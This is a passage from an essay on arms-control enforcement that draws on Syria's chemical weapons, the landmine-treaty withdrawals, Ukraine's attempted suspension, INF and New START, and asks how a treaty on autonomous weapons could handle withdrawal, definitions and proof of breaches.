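At first the OPCW could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to name the culprits. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the one on Khan Shaykhun, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the convention's members, none of whom can veto OPCW decisions, voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its new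 investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah three years earlier, in March 2017.

The investigators had some advantages that they would lack with autonomous weapons. They could compare traces of sarin with the ingredients Syria had surrendered, whereas target-selection software leaves no such traces. The rebels also had no aircraft, so an attack from the air pointed to the government.

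### What the punishments achieved

In April 2017 the United States responded to the Khan Shaykhun attack by firing 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it had come, and later that month it put financial sanctions on 271 employees of Syria's chemical weapons research centre. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites. The European Union also froze the assets of Syrian officials and scientists. In April 2021 the convention's members took away Syria's right to vote or hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any member. According to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), this penalty was to last until Syria had completed a list of measures that the OPCW's council had demanded in 2020.

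The 2013 threat of force achieved the most, since it led to the removal of most of a large stockpile before any strike. The 2017 strike did not prevent the attack on Douma a year later. Investigators documented fewer attacks after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government had recaptured most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for gas, so it is hard to tell how much the strikes contributed. Losing its vote evidently mattered little to Assad's government, which never completed the list. Ammon News reports that Mohamad Katoub, who now represents Syria at the OPCW, dates the last documented chemical attack to 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fled the country.

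Syria began to cooperate more because rebels overthrew Assad, not because of sanctions. By June 2026 the new government had facilitated 32 inspection visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. On 9 July the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had confirmed in Syria since 2014. Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in late November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle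 l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Katoub doubts that Syria will ever produce a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes have damaged the sites.

Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Syria's violations did not lead many other countries to use gas. This is somewhat reassuring, although most armies had little wish to use gas in the first place. The evidence also looks a little weaker now than in 2021, because the United States has since accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian soldiers.

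No government has bombed Russia for that, and none is likely to. Weapons treaties often have no formal means of enforcement, so each government decides for itself whom to punish, as Kaplow (2015) observes. Other governments could strike Syria at little risk because it was weak. If Russia, China or the United States broke a treaty on autonomous weapons, the other parties would have to rely mainly on reciprocity, perhaps with some economic pressure.

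### Leaving the landmine treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Anti-Personnel Mines Convention. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that they said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, followed in April. The convention lets a member leave six months after giving notice if it explains its reasons and is not at war when the six months end. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions, making a similar argument about defending itself against Russia.

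| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Critics thought these countries were abandoning the rules in the very circumstances the rules were meant for. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster-munition treaty in July 2024. That month, Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross, warned that the laws of war are made for "humanity's darkest days". Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the withdrawals an unnecessary risk to civilians.

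At the landmine treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, the members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, wanted stronger wording. The members had no breach to punish, because all five departing countries had given notice and explained their reasons, and Russia, whose invasion of Ukraine had alarmed them, never belonged to the treaty. Better inspections wouldn't have kept the five from leaving, because they weren't worried that another member was cheating. Mines had become more valuable to them, and Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to resume production.

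### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. Under Article 20 of the landmine treaty, if a country is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. Ukraine's parliament therefore voted in July 2025, with 299 votes in favour, to suspend the country's participation until the fighting stops. One reason was the "asymmetric conditions" of fighting a country that the treaty doesn't bind, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine suspends participation in Ottawa Convention on landmine ban* (2025).

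The treaty has no clause on suspension, so a Ukrainian bill relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for all treaties. Its Article 62 allows a state to withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that when it accepted the landmine ban, it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

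In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reply that treaty members gave up mines "under any circumstances", which must include wars they didn't expect. Ukraine could have foreseen that it might one day have to fight a war, even if it didn't foresee this invasion. They add that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not cover the outbreak of war.

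In *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb finds the question harder. Ukraine may have agreed to the ban on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight at a disadvantage against an enemy that uses mines. But no international tribunal has accepted a claim of fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force in 1980. Kolb concludes that the suspension could not take effect at once, so Ukraine is still bound.

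The other members agreed. Switzerland and several others objected formally, and the December meeting's final report stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The meeting called on Ukraine to keep engaging with the treaty but imposed no penalty. This was a sensible way to protect the rule without punishing a country under attack, but it is unlikely to stop a Ukrainian commander who thinks mines will save a position.

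### Treaties that inspections did not save

The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate, while the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections until 2001. American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. The INF Treaty is not a straightforward test of whether stricter treaties last longer, because the forbidden cruise missile that Washington accused Russia of building came after inspections ended. American intelligence detected the missile without inspectors, and the United States made its accusation public in 2014. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the rule, and five years of complaints did not resolve the dispute. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice, and it left that August. It also had another reason to leave, which was that China had never joined and had built many missiles of the forbidden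 range.

New START is a better test of whether strict inspections can save a treaty. From 2011 it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, complaining that the Americans wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. The two sides had already used the one extension allowed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in sight, as Wan and colleagues note.

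A government may leave a treaty it no longer wants, even if inspections show that its rival is complying. A treaty can also survive a known breach if both sides still want it. The Soviet Union began building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Many Americans wanted to withdraw in response, but the United States protested and stayed in. It signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while the dispute was still open. Egel and Vaynman write that the Soviet violations were not addressed until 1989. The missile-defence treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States lawfully withdrew because it wanted to build missile defences.

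### Do treaties usually achieve their aims?

Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to settle whether treaties work by pooling the existing statistical research. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the review covered 224 studies, and one of the team told Nautilus that these dealt with 53 treaties. The team converted each result to a common scale and compared results across fields and types of treaty.

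Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no apparent difference. There were also signs that treaties do less when more countries negotiate them.

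Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that only two of the five environmental treaties in their review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did. By those counts, the conclusion rests on two environmental treaties. Applying it to weapons goes beyond the evidence, because the review included no weapons treaty with enforcement.

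The review also left out agreements between two countries, including most of the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles. Transparency probably matters more for weapons than for human rights, because a government that learns its rival is building a forbidden weapon can build the same weapon, while it may do nothing if it learns that its rival is torturing prisoners. The review is still a good reason to doubt that a treaty changes behaviour merely because many states have signed it. But suspending Syria's vote, which was close to the kind of enforcement the researchers recommend, achieved very little.

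### How hard should it be to leave?

A notice period gives the other members time to prepare. A month might be enough for small attack drones, which have a breakout time of days. For an uncrewed fighter jet, rivals would want at least a year's warning that a member was about to leave and build one. A treaty could set different periods for different weapons, but members would then argue more about which category a new weapon belongs to.

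A long notice period is risky for a country that fears invasion. Suppose Ukraine had given six months' notice that it was leaving a weapons treaty on 1 November 2021, when Russia was massing troops near its border. The notice would have run out on 1 May 2022, more than two months after the full-scale invasion began. If the treaty also had the landmine treaty's rule on war, Ukraine could not have left until the war ended.

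That rule exists because a ban that anyone can leave on the first day of a war protects nobody. But it also gives a worried government a reason to leave while it still can. Finland and its neighbours could withdraw because they were at peace, and they had seen from Ukraine's experience what would happen if they waited. Kolb adds that such clauses may discourage states from joining at all. In a treaty on autonomous weapons, this clause could do more harm than any other, because the countries most afraid of invasion also have the most to gain from the weapons.

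Drafters could forbid withdrawal during a war between members but apply the ban only between members, as the Geneva Protocol did. Estonia might accept that, but the ban would not protect civilians in wars with non-members, which seem the most likely.

### Keeping the definitions up to date

A fixed expiry date is easy to agree on but dangerous later, because the parties have to negotiate again even if relations have collapsed, as New START showed. A treaty without an expiry date needs a way to revise its definitions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when the OPCW's council recommends a change to the lists of chemicals, the change takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the members decide together.

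A similar procedure would suit a list of autonomous weapons, but armies expect to use the weapons they buy for decades. A government that has just spent billions on a drone will object when other members propose to list it, and may leave if they insist. Reviews can also weaken a ban. Members whose security has worsened will ask for exceptions, and the others will have to choose between loosening the rule and losing members. Forbidding such requests would make little sense, though, because a government that can't ask for an exception can still give notice of withdrawal.

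### Responses short of ending the treaty

If the only answer to a breach is to withdraw, governments will either overlook small violations or destroy the treaty over them. Egel and Vaynman note that since 1972, American and Russian arms treaties have included joint commissions in which the two sides work through suspected breaches in private. A treaty on autonomous weapons could begin with similar talks. If they failed, the accused state would have to produce its recordings of particular attacks. After that, it could lose its vote and then its access to other members' drone parts. Finally, the state it had attacked could be allowed to use autonomous weapons against it for a limited time.

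Every extra step gives the violator more time, and a few months can decide a war. The violator may also decide that mild penalties are worth accepting. The last step is dangerous for a different reason: if one side mistook a drone malfunction for a violation, both armies would end up using autonomous weapons. Drafters would have to write that step into the treaty explicitly, because the general law of treaties restricts suspending humanitarian protections in response to a breach.

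The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a penalty of this kind. If a party complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the United States, which had left the deal in 2018, went to war with Iran alongside Israel in February 2026. The clause had given neither side a reason to return to the deal.

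### Who decides that a breach has occurred

The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, but Russia, China and the United States can each veto a finding against themselves or an ally. A vote among the treaty's members avoids the veto and worked in Syria's case, although it took years and countries voted partly according to their alliances. If each government judges for itself, it can respond the same day, but it may be wrong or lying. The parties also can't expect UN officials to step in. Responsible Statecraft reports that when Ukraine announced it was suspending the landmine treaty, the UN's disarmament chief told the treaty's members to settle any dispute among themselves.

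A treaty could have a technical body establish the facts before its members vote on penalties. The body would report whether a person had chosen the target, how confident it was in that finding, and whether the accused army had handed over its recordings. The standard of proof would be hard to set. The OPCW's investigators named the Syrian air force once they had "reasonable grounds" to believe it was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Because it is so hard to prove that software chose a target, a treaty with a high standard would almost never find anyone guilty, while one with a low standard would sometimes condemn an army whose pilot had hit the wrong lorry.

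Drafters could reduce the problem by making it a breach in itself to withhold or lose too many recordings. Inspectors can show that a recording is missing far more easily than they can reconstruct what a destroyed drone's software did. The treaty would still have to allow for accidental losses, so a state could hide some violations by claiming that it had lost the recordings by accident.
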